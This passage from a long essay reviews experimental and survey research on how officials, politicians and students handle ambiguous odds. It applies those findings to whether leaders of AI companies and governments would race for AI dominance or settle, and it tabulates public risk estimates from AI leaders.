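*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on over 63,000 such judgements, collected from 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. Nearly all officials (96%) would have done better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

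Overconfidence of this size can outweigh ambiguity aversion. Suppose an official with an insensitivity index of 0.4 and an aversion index of 0.1 believes an event has a 90% chance. The official will act as if it had a known 69% chance. If the true chance is 58%, the official will still act too readily.

These were quick survey answers, however, and judgments made after careful thought may differ. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the forecasts were underconfident.

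Other recent research on officials has mostly measured their beliefs or their reactions to evidence. Dewies, de-Wit and Reisch (2025), in *Assumptions about behaviour influence*, surveyed 1,015 Dutch officials and found that those who thought people were more cooperative and easier to influence supported more government intervention. Briscese and List (2026) have published a plan for an experiment to test whether policymakers dislike field experiments or merely doubt their reliability. The question resembles the problem of separating ambiguity attitudes from beliefs, but it concerns policy evaluation rather than bets with unknown odds.

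### Elected politicians and citizens

Most studies comparing politicians with other people use choices with known odds, so they provide evidence about risk and framing, not ambiguity.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same tasks as samples of citizens. One was the "Asian disease" problem, in which people choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble at known odds. Some read about lives saved and others about lives lost, although the outcomes are the same. The study's supporting materials give these results:

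| Choice | Members of parliament | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble, outcomes described as gains | 41% | 36% |
| Took the gamble, outcomes described as losses | 80% | 71% |
| Voted for more money for a failing programme | 84% | 71% |

Politicians were at least as easily swayed by the wording as citizens. They gambled somewhat more often in both versions, but only 154 of them did this task, and the margins of error overlap. The result in the third row is more reliable because it comes from 382 politicians. They considered a government loan scheme that had returned less than the $500 million invested. Officials wanted another $100 million, which they projected would recover everything. Politicians were also more inclined than citizens to keep a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo.

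In an experiment described in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, however, politicians were less risk averse for gains and less risk seeking for losses than students were, though they also violated expected utility theory. The two studies used different comparison groups and tasks, so the switch from gains to losses could well affect politicians less than students but no less than the public.

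### From a personal attitude to a state's decision

Berger and Bosetti argue that many negotiators have considerable autonomy, so their preferences can affect what governments agree to. A negotiator under strict instructions has much less room to act on personal preferences. Berger and Bosetti are replying to a long-standing argument that officials' personal traits hardly matter because officials act for broader interests.

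Acting for others may also change people's attitudes to ambiguity. In *Collective choices under ambiguity* (2017), participants chose between an urn with a known 45% chance of a prize and one with an unknown chance, either alone or in groups of three. In some groups the majority decided, and in others one or two randomly chosen members did. Most people's attitudes were consistent across these settings, but responsibility for others tended to make participants more ambiguity averse.

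A sense of public duty does not necessarily remove a bias, either. *The effect of psychological bias on public officials’ attitudes*, another study of framing, reports that officials who read negatively worded information about risks were more reluctant to use indirect policy instruments than direct ones. The effect was stronger when the researchers had prompted them to think of the public interest instead of their own.

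How a government decides may matter as much as who is in it. If its members were drawn at random from people like the Paris delegates, 15% of whom were ambiguity seeking, a cabinet of nine would have a majority of ambiguity seekers less than 1% of the time and a majority of ambiguity-averse members about 68% of the time. If one leader decided alone, the chance of that leader being an ambiguity seeker would be 15%. Real leaders are not drawn at random, however, and those who reach the top may be more or less ambiguity averse than the average delegate.

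Ambiguity aversion can also favour action. Suppose a flood barrier costs $6 billion and would prevent a flood that would cause $100 billion in damage. Experts put the chance of the flood at between 1% and 9%. A government that uses the midpoint of 5% expects to lose $5 billion without the barrier, so it does not build. A government that follows the maxmin rule uses the highest estimate, 9%, so it expects to lose $9 billion and builds. Berger and Bosetti make the same point about climate change, where the recommended cuts in emissions are larger in models that allow for ambiguity aversion.

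A single decision, such as the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, reveals little about a leader's attitude to ambiguity. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), a radio report, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%. President Obama ordered the raid anyway and later called it "a 55-45 situation". An ambiguity-seeking president might have done so, but so might one who followed maxmin and thought a 40% chance was good enough. To tell them apart, one would need to know whether Obama would have ordered the raid if the chance had been known to be 40%.

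## Does the attitude change when a rival is involved or others will judge the choice?

The Paris delegates bet on balls in urns. At work, their success usually depends on what other governments choose, their superiors and voters will judge the result, and they seldom decide alone. Researchers have studied, mostly with students, how each of these conditions affects attitudes to unknown odds.

### Betting on another person's choice

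People are often reluctant to depend on a stranger's goodwill. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed this to betrayal aversion, which means that people mind a loss more if somebody's selfishness caused it than if bad luck did. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, tested whether attitudes to ambiguity could explain the reluctance instead. They randomly assigned 248 students in Rotterdam to bet on one of three things:

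- whether a card from a deck with an unknown mix carried the letter A, B or C
- which of three snacks an anonymous partner would choose
- how a partner would divide money in a trust game, from an equal split to a selfish one.

Because each bet had three possible outcomes, the researchers could use a belief hedge to measure both ambiguity indices. The prize was €15.

| Bet on | Aversion (b), mean | Aversion (b), median | Insensitivity (a), mean | Insensitivity (a), median |
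|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Partner's snack | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Partner's choice in the trust game | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Students were significantly averse to ambiguity only when they bet on the card. Their aversion did not differ significantly between the two bets on a person, so Li and colleagues conclude that aversion depends on whether a person makes the choice, but not on whether that person's interests conflict with the student's. The competence effect may explain this, because students may have felt they understood fellow students better than a deck of marked cards.

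Insensitivity was highest in the trust game, perhaps because it is harder to predict what a partner will do when money is at stake between the two players. Li and colleagues infer that people would rather bet on the partner than on the card when winning is unlikely, and on the card when winning is likely. The median indices support this. Someone with those indices would treat a believed 10% chance like a known 14% chance for the card and a known 22% chance for the trust game. They would treat a believed 90% chance like a known 86% chance for the card and a known 79% chance for the trust game. But the mean indices do not support the inference, because they imply a preference for the trust game at every likelihood.

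The bets also paid out when a student correctly predicted selfish behaviour, so they measure attitudes to not knowing what a partner will do and may not capture how much people mind being betrayed. The partner was only partly a rival, since both players gained if one trusted and the other split the money equally.

Even so, attitudes to ambiguity helped predict who trusted their partner. In the trust experiment discussed earlier, which included the 80 students in the last row of the table, a participant who was one standard deviation more ambiguity averse was about 8 percentage points less likely to trust. Insensitivity made people act less on their beliefs. Being one standard deviation more optimistic about the partner raised the chance of trusting by 26 percentage points for a participant with no insensitivity (a = 0), but by only 15 points at a = 0.34.

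### Games with a rival or an ally

In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) compared a game in which players do best by making different choices with one in which they do best by making the same choice.

| Game | Player's choice | Payoff if the other chooses the same | Payoff if the other chooses differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry | Enter | €5 | €25 |
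| Market entry | Stay out | €15 | €20 |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | €25 | €5 |
| Stag hunt | Play safe | €20 | €15 |

Players stated how likely they thought the other player was to make each choice. The researchers then compared the sure amount each player would accept in place of the game with the sure amount the same player would accept in place of a lottery with the same payoffs and those stated odds.

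The median player neither liked nor disliked depending on another person as such. In the market-entry game, however, the median player acted as if the more favourable response was 21 percentage points more likely than they had said, and in the stag hunt as if it was about 7 points less likely. These figures exclude 102 of the 228 participants, who gave inconsistent answers. With nearly everyone included, the figures are 10 points more likely and 13 points less likely, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

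The result does not imply that people are too eager to enter markets. Of the 126 players in the main analysis, 101 stayed out. For them, the favourable response was for the other player to enter, which paid them €20 instead of €15. Most players also valued the option they had rejected, usually entering, at less than their own stated odds implied.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether people dislike this kind of uncertainty. Bruttel and colleagues describe work by Greiner in which people paid a lot to avoid depending on a partner, even though they thought the partner would probably treat them well. They also cite an experiment by Ivanov in which 32% of participants sought uncertainty about the other player and 22% were averse to it. In *Attitudes to Uncertainty in a Strategic Setting* (2017), a large majority of participants violated Savage's theory when facing other players, but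 they did not show the consistent attitudes to ambiguity found in experiments on individual decisions. Noise or systematic errors in judging probabilities could explain their choices.

Kelsey and le Roux (2017), in *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Li and colleagues. Their 181 students in Delhi and Exeter sought ambiguity in urn bets but seemed averse to it in games, where many chose an option with a certain payoff. In two of the games, 63% and 73% of the students who had such an option against a local opponent chose it.

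Differences in method may largely explain this conflict. The urn bets had only about a one-in-three chance of winning, which makes ambiguity seeking more likely. In the games, a guaranteed payoff also appeals to people who dislike risk or expect the opponent to choose badly. Li and colleagues' belief hedge removes both influences, so their result is better evidence about attitudes to ambiguity. Kelsey and le Roux may still be right about behaviour, since a player who expects the worst of an opponent will act cautiously whatever the reason.

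*Uncertainty aversion in game theory* found that how people played was correlated with their own attitudes to uncertainty. Changing their beliefs about an opponent's attitude to risk or ambiguity also affected how they played, and the effect was larger for risk.

### A joint project with unknown odds

In these games, the uncertainty was about the other player. A group can also face unknown odds about its project, for example about how much it must spend to prevent a disaster. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues (2022) studied this with 1,500 people chosen to represent the Spanish population.

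Each member of a five-person group had €5 in a shared safe. A thief might take everything, but the members could contribute to better security. In the version with known odds, security cost either €5 or €10, with equal probability. If the group raised enough, the chance of theft was 10%; otherwise it was 90%. In other versions, participants learned only that the cost was €5 or €10, or that security would work "at least" 8 times in 10, or both.

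The researchers expected ambiguity to raise contributions if people follow the maxmin rule. With known odds, increasing the group's total from €5 to €10 raises its chance of keeping the remaining money from 50% to 90%. When both the cost and the effectiveness of security are ambiguous, the same increase raises the worst-case chance from 0% to 80%.

Ambiguity had no significant effect on average contributions. Compared with the version with known odds, they were €0.10 lower when only the effectiveness was ambiguous, €0.02 lower when only the cost was, and €0.02 higher when both were. Given the margins of error, ambiguity is unlikely to have raised the average contribution of €2.72 by more than about 8% in any version.

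This may be partly because people were already generous. At €2.72 each, a group of five would raise €13.60, more than the highest possible cost, so even a maxmin player had little reason to give more. The instructions also did not highlight the missing probabilities, and participants may have treated "at least 8 out of 10" much like "9 out of 10". In every version, they were unsure what the other four would give, which may have mattered more to them. People who expected the others to give more gave more themselves.

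Participants who were ambiguity averse in a separate urn task contributed slightly less than others, and this difference was larger when both features of the project were ambiguous. Maxmin predicts the opposite. Risk-averse participants gave more when the cost was ambiguous than when all the odds were known. The researchers tested several such interactions, so some may be due to chance.

The experiment by Cabrales and colleagues shows that people can be unsure about a project's odds without contributing less to it. The researchers suggest that policymakers need not worry much about ambiguity in problems such as climate change, but a €5 game with members of the public is not enough to support that conclusion.

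### When others will judge the outcome

Heath and Tversky explained the competence effect partly by credit and blame. If fear of blame also makes people avoid unknown odds, they should do so less when nobody can tell whether they have lost.

Researchers tested this with 140 students in the Netherlands, each of whom won one of two DVDs. Most students strongly preferred one film, but an observer could not guess which. The students first assigned a symbol to each DVD, then drew a card and rolled a die to see which symbol won. On one type of card, three of the six numbers led to each symbol, and on the other, the student did not know how many did. Some students wrote down in front of the experimenter which DVD they wanted, while others kept it to themselves. The table gives the share who chose the known odds.

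| | Experimenter knew the preference | Preference was private |
|---|---|---|
| Both cards cost the same | 65% | 33% |
| Card with unknown odds was €0.50 cheaper | 43% | 17% |

Privacy reduced the share choosing known odds by about 30 percentage points. The effect remained when known odds cost €0.50 more, which gave indifferent students a reason to take the cheaper card. Students valued their preferred DVD only €2.19 more than the other on average, so those who paid the extra €0.50 gave up a good part of what they stood to gain.

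In a smaller experiment, 41 students chose between two imaginary prizes, €15 with a known even chance and €16 with unknown odds. Half of those who answered anonymously chose the known odds, compared with 15 of the 19 who had to give their name and email address because an economist might ask them to explain their choice. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, but it agrees with a 1986 experiment by Curley and co-authors, in which a larger audience increased ambiguity aversion.

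The researchers who ran the DVD experiment suggest that people may need to fear criticism to be ambiguity averse at all. That conclusion is too strong for groups of 30 or 40 students. Students who had not written down a preference could also more easily decide afterwards that they had wanted the DVD they won. The researchers reply that students always knew whether they had won, so any disappointment with themselves should have been the same in both conditions. Yet of the 40 students who chose unknown odds in private and had a preference, 26 later said they had won the DVD they preferred, more than chance would readily explain.

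Officials usually have to defend their decisions to people who know what they were trying to achieve, just as the experimenter knew the preference of students who wrote it down. This should make officials more ambiguity averse than they would be in private. It may also have affected the Paris delegates, who chose their urns in interviews. An official who keeps a policy's aims vague can more easily call the outcome a success, and so is closer to the position of the students who did not write down their preference.

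In these experiments, the option with known odds was also the easier one to defend. Officials often have no option with known odds. Fear of criticism may then push them towards what their critics consider normal, such as following precedent or expert advice, even if its odds are as unclear as those of the alternatives.

### Discussion, votes and decisions for others

Leaders usually talk to colleagues before they decide. In *Ambiguity attitudes*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2012) tested how such conversations affect attitudes to ambiguity. They had 272 students in California bet on the colour of a slip of paper drawn from an envelope. Each envelope held 36 slips, with 9 to 14 red and the rest an unknown mix of green and blue. Someone neutral to ambiguity would bet on green or blue if there were fewer than 12 red slips, and on red if there were more.

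When they decided alone, 60% of the students were neutral, 8% ambiguity averse and 12% ambiguity seeking. The other 20% followed no consistent pattern. Aversion may have been rare because the chance of winning was only about one in three. Letting students pick their colour also helped keep aversion low. In a similar experiment where another 132 students could not pick, about 24% were averse.

The students then discussed the bets in pairs and bet again, each for their own money. The researchers matched neutral students with others where possible, and these are the numbers who changed their attitude to their partner's:

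| Neutral student paired with | Partner became neutral | Neutral student adopted partner's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-averse student | 9 | 10 |
| Ambiguity-seeking student | 22 | 9 |
| Inconsistent student | 28 | 18 |

Neutral students were clearly more persuasive than ambiguity-seeking students, and perhaps more persuasive than inconsistent ones, but they showed no advantage over ambiguity-averse students. Discussion in a committee might therefore reduce ambiguity seeking without reducing ambiguity aversion. However, only 22 students were averse at the start, so the comparison with them could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

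In some sessions, students who won received an extra $1.25 if they and their partner had made the same choices throughout. The bonus raised the rate of agreement from 30.5% to 84% but did not change which attitudes were more persuasive. Some of the extra agreement may not have involved persuasion, since two neutral students could earn the bonus by agreeing to bet on green instead of blue.

Charness and colleagues describe another experiment, by Keck, Diecidue and Budescu, in which ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking both became less common after discussion and neutrality became more common, although participants had no financial reason to agree. Discussion reduced ambiguity seeking in both experiments, but it reduced aversion only in the one by Keck and colleagues.

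Responsibility for other people may counteract any move towards ambiguity neutrality, since it tended to increase ambiguity aversion in the urn experiment discussed earlier, which used groups of three.

Those groups of three are the closest of these designs to a cabinet or board that votes, because a majority could bind everyone to one choice. A board that must decide unanimously is more like the pairs who earned a bonus for agreeing. A leader who consults colleagues and then decides alone is more like a student in the sessions without a bonus, where about 70% of pairs still disagreed after talking. The groups in both experiments had no rival and did not have to answer to outsiders afterwards, as a cabinet does.

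## How does a race for AI dominance compare with the bets in the experiments?

Heads of AI companies and governments have rivals and critics. At some point they may have to choose between a race and a settlement. In a settlement, each party gives up racing and gets an assured share of the benefits of advanced AI. A race offers an unknown chance of the dominance prize, the lasting strategic or commercial advantage that the winner might gain. It also carries an unknown chance of disaster, such as losing control of the technology.

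*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes for a country: it wins safely, a rival wins safely, or a disaster ruins everyone. Ellsberg's urn bets had nothing like the third outcome. A country could also reach a settlement with its rival instead of racing. Some later experiments let people take a sure amount of money instead of a bet, but that choice did not need a rival's agreement. *The IAEA Solution* describes one possible settlement, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

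### What a decision to race would reveal

Ellsberg's players chose between two bets, but a leader who is offered a settlement chooses between a bet and a sure thing, so attitudes to risk matter as well as attitudes to ambiguity. Kocher and colleagues also had their participants value bets with known odds. Participants valued a 10% chance of winning €20 at more than its expected value of €2, which means they were risk seeking. They were also risk seeking for an even chance of a loss, but risk averse for an even chance of a gain and for a 10% chance of a loss. People like these might race for an unlikely prize even if they knew the odds exactly.

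Racing doesn't require any special attitude to uncertainty. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both know how the risk of disaster grows as the technology advances. Each firm would stop if the other did, but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The model contains no ambiguity about the disaster, though an observer might conclude from the firms' behavior that they like unknown odds.

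A decision to race is therefore not, by itself, evidence of ambiguity seeking.

### Which way each influence pushes

| Influence | Favours racing if | Favours settling if |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of winning | The leader thinks winning is unlikely | The leader thinks winning is fairly likely |
| Framing | Falling behind feels like a loss | The settlement feels like a gain |
| Felt competence | The leader feels expert in what decides the race | The leader feels less informed than others |
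| More ambiguity | Winning is a long shot | The odds are moderate or better |
| Higher stakes | No clear case | The leader focuses on a likely gain or an unlikely disaster |
| Rivalry | The rival will race anyway | The rival will keep an agreement |
| Accountability | Critics would blame the leader for falling behind | Critics would blame the leader for gambling |

The first row covers only the effect of ambiguity. A leader who thinks winning is likely has more reason to race than one who thinks it is unlikely, but not knowing the odds makes racing less appealing to the first leader.

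**Odds and framing.** Low odds and a fear of falling behind are overlapping reasons to race. Suppose a leading company sees a settlement as a certain loss of 40 units of value and a race as an 80% chance of losing 50. With a = 0.4 and b = 0, its head treats the 80% like a known 68%, expects to lose 34 units and prefers to race. If the head instead measures from the worst outcome, a loss of 50, the settlement is a sure gain of 10 and the race is a 20% chance of gaining 50. The head then treats the 20% like a known 32%, expects to gain 16 and still prefers to race. The likely loss and the unlikely gain describe the same bet here, so the fourfold pattern shouldn't be counted as a separate reason to race for each.

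Framing matters only to the extent that people treat gains and losses differently. Students in the thirty-country experiment were less averse to ambiguity for losses than for gains, so framing the race in terms of losses may make its unknown odds less off-putting. Even when people know the odds, they are more willing to gamble over likely losses than over likely gains, as most members of parliament were in the "Asian disease" problem.

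*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied the effect of a player's position in a race. Its 338 participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would have a setback, up to a stated maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

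Participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafely if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices if both players had just played safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. If a player had just chosen unsafely, the estimates suggest that being behind made another unsafe choice slightly less likely. These analyses were exploratory, and the players knew the maximum risk and bore it alone.

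The head of an AI company would be betting partly on their own organisation, which they know better than almost anyone, and people often like betting on things they know well. But a leader may feel competent to win the race and not to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Physicians, for example, were no more comfortable betting on a new disease than on share prices.

Leaders may also be overconfident, which is a matter of belief. *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2026) shows how overconfidence can make a newcomer try harder and so help them reach the top. An early win makes the newcomer more overconfident if they were unlikely to be very able in the first place, and less overconfident otherwise. But overconfidence does not always speed up a race. In an earlier model, from *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and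 Sekeris, 2024), it reduces both players' effort when two equally capable players compete, but can increase effort when there are more than two players.

Nobody has run a race for AI dominance before, so it resembles a bet on an urn from which nobody has seen a draw. Students disliked such urns most, but they were betting at even odds. Under the weighted rule, a long shot becomes more attractive as a, the amount of ambiguity a person perceives, increases. If a rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the weight on the best case stays at 0.375, a person who believes the chance of winning is 10% goes from treating it like a known 21% chance to treating it like a known 26.5% chance. A person who believes the chance is 60% goes from treating it like a known 51% chance to treating it like a known 46.5% chance.

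Models of technology races mostly treat uncertainty as risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, moderate uncertainty about the technology gives countries more reason to pause, because neither is sure it could win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, compare countries that know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut back on safety to win. On balance, public information is less dangerous than private information unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Even countries that know neither side's capabilities know the probability of each level, so they face compound risk rather than ambiguity.

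When an experiment at Addis Ababa University doubled the stakes, students became less willing to gamble at known odds. This was the main reason they seemed more ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains. Compared with a sure amount, which is what a settlement would offer, they valued unlikely gains with unknown odds about the same as before. They valued likely gains less and became more averse to unlikely losses. This pattern would favour settling if it continued at much higher stakes, but going from a €40 prize to control of advanced AI is a huge extrapolation.

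**Accountability.** Students were more likely to choose known odds when the experimenter knew their preferences. A settlement might likewise be easier to defend than a gamble, but only if critics see the choice that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An official who expects to be blamed for losing the race has a reason to race, whatever their own attitude to ambiguity.

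### A believed 10% chance of dominance

Suppose a leader believes there is a 10% chance of winning the dominance prize. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates of any real leader's attitude. The last column shows a more confident leader for comparison.

| Attitude | Treats a believed 10% like a known | Treats a believed 60% like a known |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10% | 60% |
| Insensitive and mildly averse (a = 0.4, b = 0.1) | 21% | 51% |
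| More sensitive, equally averse (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 9% | 54% |
| Ambiguity seeking (a = 0.2, b = −0.1) | 23% | 63% |
| Maxmin, with a range of 8 points either side | 2% | 52% |

Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and each leader cares only about expected value when the odds are known. The insensitive leader values the race at 21 and would reject a settlement worth 15, while the more sensitive leader values the race at only 9 and would accept it. The two are equally averse to ambiguity overall, so we could not predict from b alone which of them would race. The maxmin leader thinks the chance of winning could be anywhere from 2% to 18%, uses the 2% to value the race, and would accept any settlement worth more than 2.

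Insensitivity also makes it harder to share the prize among many rivals. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and two rivals each correctly believe they have a 50% chance of winning it. If both have insensitivity a = 0.4 and aversion b = 0.1, each will settle for 45, which leaves 10 to divide between them. Five rivals with the same a and b who each have a 20% chance will accept no less than 27 apiece, or 135 in total. No division of the prize can satisfy all five, although they are just as averse to ambiguity as the two rivals. A settlement among them would also have to offer something else, such as protection from disaster.

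### Adding a chance of disaster

Suppose the leader also believes racing carries a 10% chance of disaster, again with unknown odds, and that a settlement would remove it. Insensitivity inflates this chance too, so with a = 0.4 and b = 0, the leader treats it like a known 26%. The table compares a neutral leader with one who treats the chance of winning like 21% and the chance of disaster like 26%, for disasters of different severity.

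| Harm from disaster (prize = 100) | Value of racing, neutral leader | Value of racing, insensitive leader |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 0 | −5 |
| 1,000 | −90 | −239 |

The net effect therefore depends largely on how bad the leader thinks a disaster would be. In this example, insensitivity makes racing more attractive if the harm is less than about 69, and less attractive if it is greater. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm to exceed the benefit of a safe victory, as it surely would in the case of human extinction. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hostile possible rival.

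Insensitivity also changes how a leader values partial safety measures. If better testing halves the believed chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, the insensitive leader treats it as a fall from 26% to 23%, a drop of 3 points compared with 5 for a neutral leader. Removing the danger completely would count as a drop of the full 26 points. Such a leader might undervalue measures that make the race safer but care a great deal about an agreement that ends it.

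However, the straight line is a poor guide to chances much below 10%. The actuaries' prices suggest that people give much more weight to very unlikely losses when the odds are unknown. But people who have watched many draws from an ambiguous source give less weight to its unlikely events. A company that has released many AI models without a disaster may therefore give too little weight to the danger of one.

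### If the rival may race anyway

A settlement offers an assured share only if the other side keeps to it. A leader who doubts that it will faces ambiguity in both the race and the settlement, and aversion to ambiguity doesn't determine which is better.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race already under way, in which the loser gets almost nothing and a disaster hits both sides equally. If the chance of disaster is the same whoever goes first, it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Even a slim chance of controlling the technology is then better than none, however bad the disaster would be.

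If the rival were certain to continue, both leaders in the illustration would race. The insensitive leader would compare 21 with 0, and the maxmin leader would compare 2 with 0, even though the maxmin leader would also accept any assured share above 2. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser removes the pressure to go first.

But the cancellation depends on the rival going ahead regardless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and slow down or speed up at any time, so restraint by one can lead to restraint by the other. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because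 a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

In this model, two firms that start level at the safety limit do better by both keeping to it than by both racing forever if the effective hazard exceeds

(1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which their profits grow when both race. If safety advances at half the top speed and profits would grow by 4% a year, the threshold is 2% a year. A firm that believes the hazard is 1% prefers that both race, but one that treats an unknown 1% like a known 3% prefers that both hold back. Aversion to an ambiguous disaster can therefore favour restraint here, whereas in Tan's model it makes no difference.

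Ambiguity about the rival has a less predictable effect. Kelsey and Melkonyan (2018), in *Contests with ambiguity*, find that when players in a contest don't know each other's strategies, the effect depends on whether optimism or pessimism dominates. Hellmann and Thijssen (2016), in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, show that even the worst case can be hard to identify. Their maxmin firm does not know how fast a market will grow. Slow growth would reduce its income, but fast growth would bring in a competitor sooner. If competition would take a large enough share of the firm's income, fast growth can be the worst case for moving first.

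In their numerical examples, more ambiguity still makes the maxmin firm wait for a better market before it invests. This can make even a firm with lower costs than its rival move second. But the second firm in their model can still make money by investing later, so waiting is much less dangerous than in Tan's race.

### Who would be most tempted, and who least?

A leader is most plausibly attracted to unknown odds when their country is behind. Such a leader has a low chance of winning and probably sees falling further behind as a loss. The closest match in the experiments is the bet with a 10% chance of winning €10 and a 90% chance of losing €10, where most participants preferred unknown odds. Kocher and colleagues call this their only robust result for mixed bets. If the leader also feels competent and doubts that the rival will keep an agreement, almost everything favours racing. Roussel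 and colleagues describe a situation in which the leading country pauses while the one behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

Two things weaken this case. First, the participants had to take one of the two bets, whereas a leader can refuse both by settling. Second, in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a country that is behind and not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so a country in a poor position may not gamble.

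Ambiguity aversion is most plausible for a leader who is ahead, fears a disaster far worse than losing, and can get a settlement that the rival will honour. The global study found that aversion grows as a gain becomes more likely, and insurers' prices suggest strong aversion to unlikely losses. Most of the Paris delegates avoided unknown odds. A settlement would also give the leader a clear alternative to compare with the race, and such comparisons tend to increase people's dislike of ambiguity.

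The case for ambiguity aversion is stronger than the case for ambiguity attraction if a settlement with the rival is enforceable and removes most of the danger, because a possible disaster then counts fully against racing. Without such a settlement, both cases are weak, because the rival's expected behaviour may matter more than anyone's attitude to ambiguity.

### If leaders expect to win

The prediction changes if leaders think their chances are good. An insensitive leader who believes the chance of winning is 10% overvalues the race because the odds are unknown. If the same leader believes the chance is 60%, they treat it like a known 51% and undervalue the race, so the unknown odds make a settlement more attractive.

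Yet this leader is harder to satisfy, because the race seems worth 51 instead of 21. Confidence raises the value of racing by much more than ambiguity aversion lowers it. Two rivals who each believe they have a 60% chance of winning cannot both be right, but each will demand at least 51, for a total of 102. If they also feel competent enough to be ambiguity seeking, with a = 0.2 and b = −0.1, the total rises to 126.

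*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Either point could change a confident leader's mind without changing their attitude to ambiguity. For example, if both rivals came to believe the prize was worth 80 instead of 100, the two who held out for 51 would each accept 41. A settlement worth 100 in total would then leave 18 to divide between them.

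## What do AI leaders' statements and decisions show?

No published study appears to have measured the ambiguity attitudes of AI executives, AI researchers or officials responsible for AI. The closest study is Berger and Bosetti's experiment with delegates at the Paris climate conference. AI leaders' public statements and decisions are only indirect evidence of their attitudes, because people with very different attitudes could say and do the same things.

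### Numbers, ranges and refusals

People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" to mean their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The statements below come from a treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and three news reports: *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) and *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026).

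| Person | Date | Statement | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By November 2025 | 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Range | *An International Agreement* |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By September 2026 | About 20% | Single number | Scribner |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | "sailing in unknown waters" | No odds | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | By September 2026 | Much less likely than nuclear war | Comparison | Scribner |
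| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | The worries are "made up" | No odds | Martindale |
| President Donald Trump | September 2026 | "whoever wins AI, wins" | No odds | Hendrix |

Only Amodei and Musk gave figures. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed a 2023 statement, quoted by Tan, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but it contained no odds. None of these statements includes an estimate of the chance that a particular company or country will win. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that winning mattered a great deal, but he did not say how likely it was to win.

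Researchers at the companies have been more willing to give numbers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be ranked because their periods and conditions differ.

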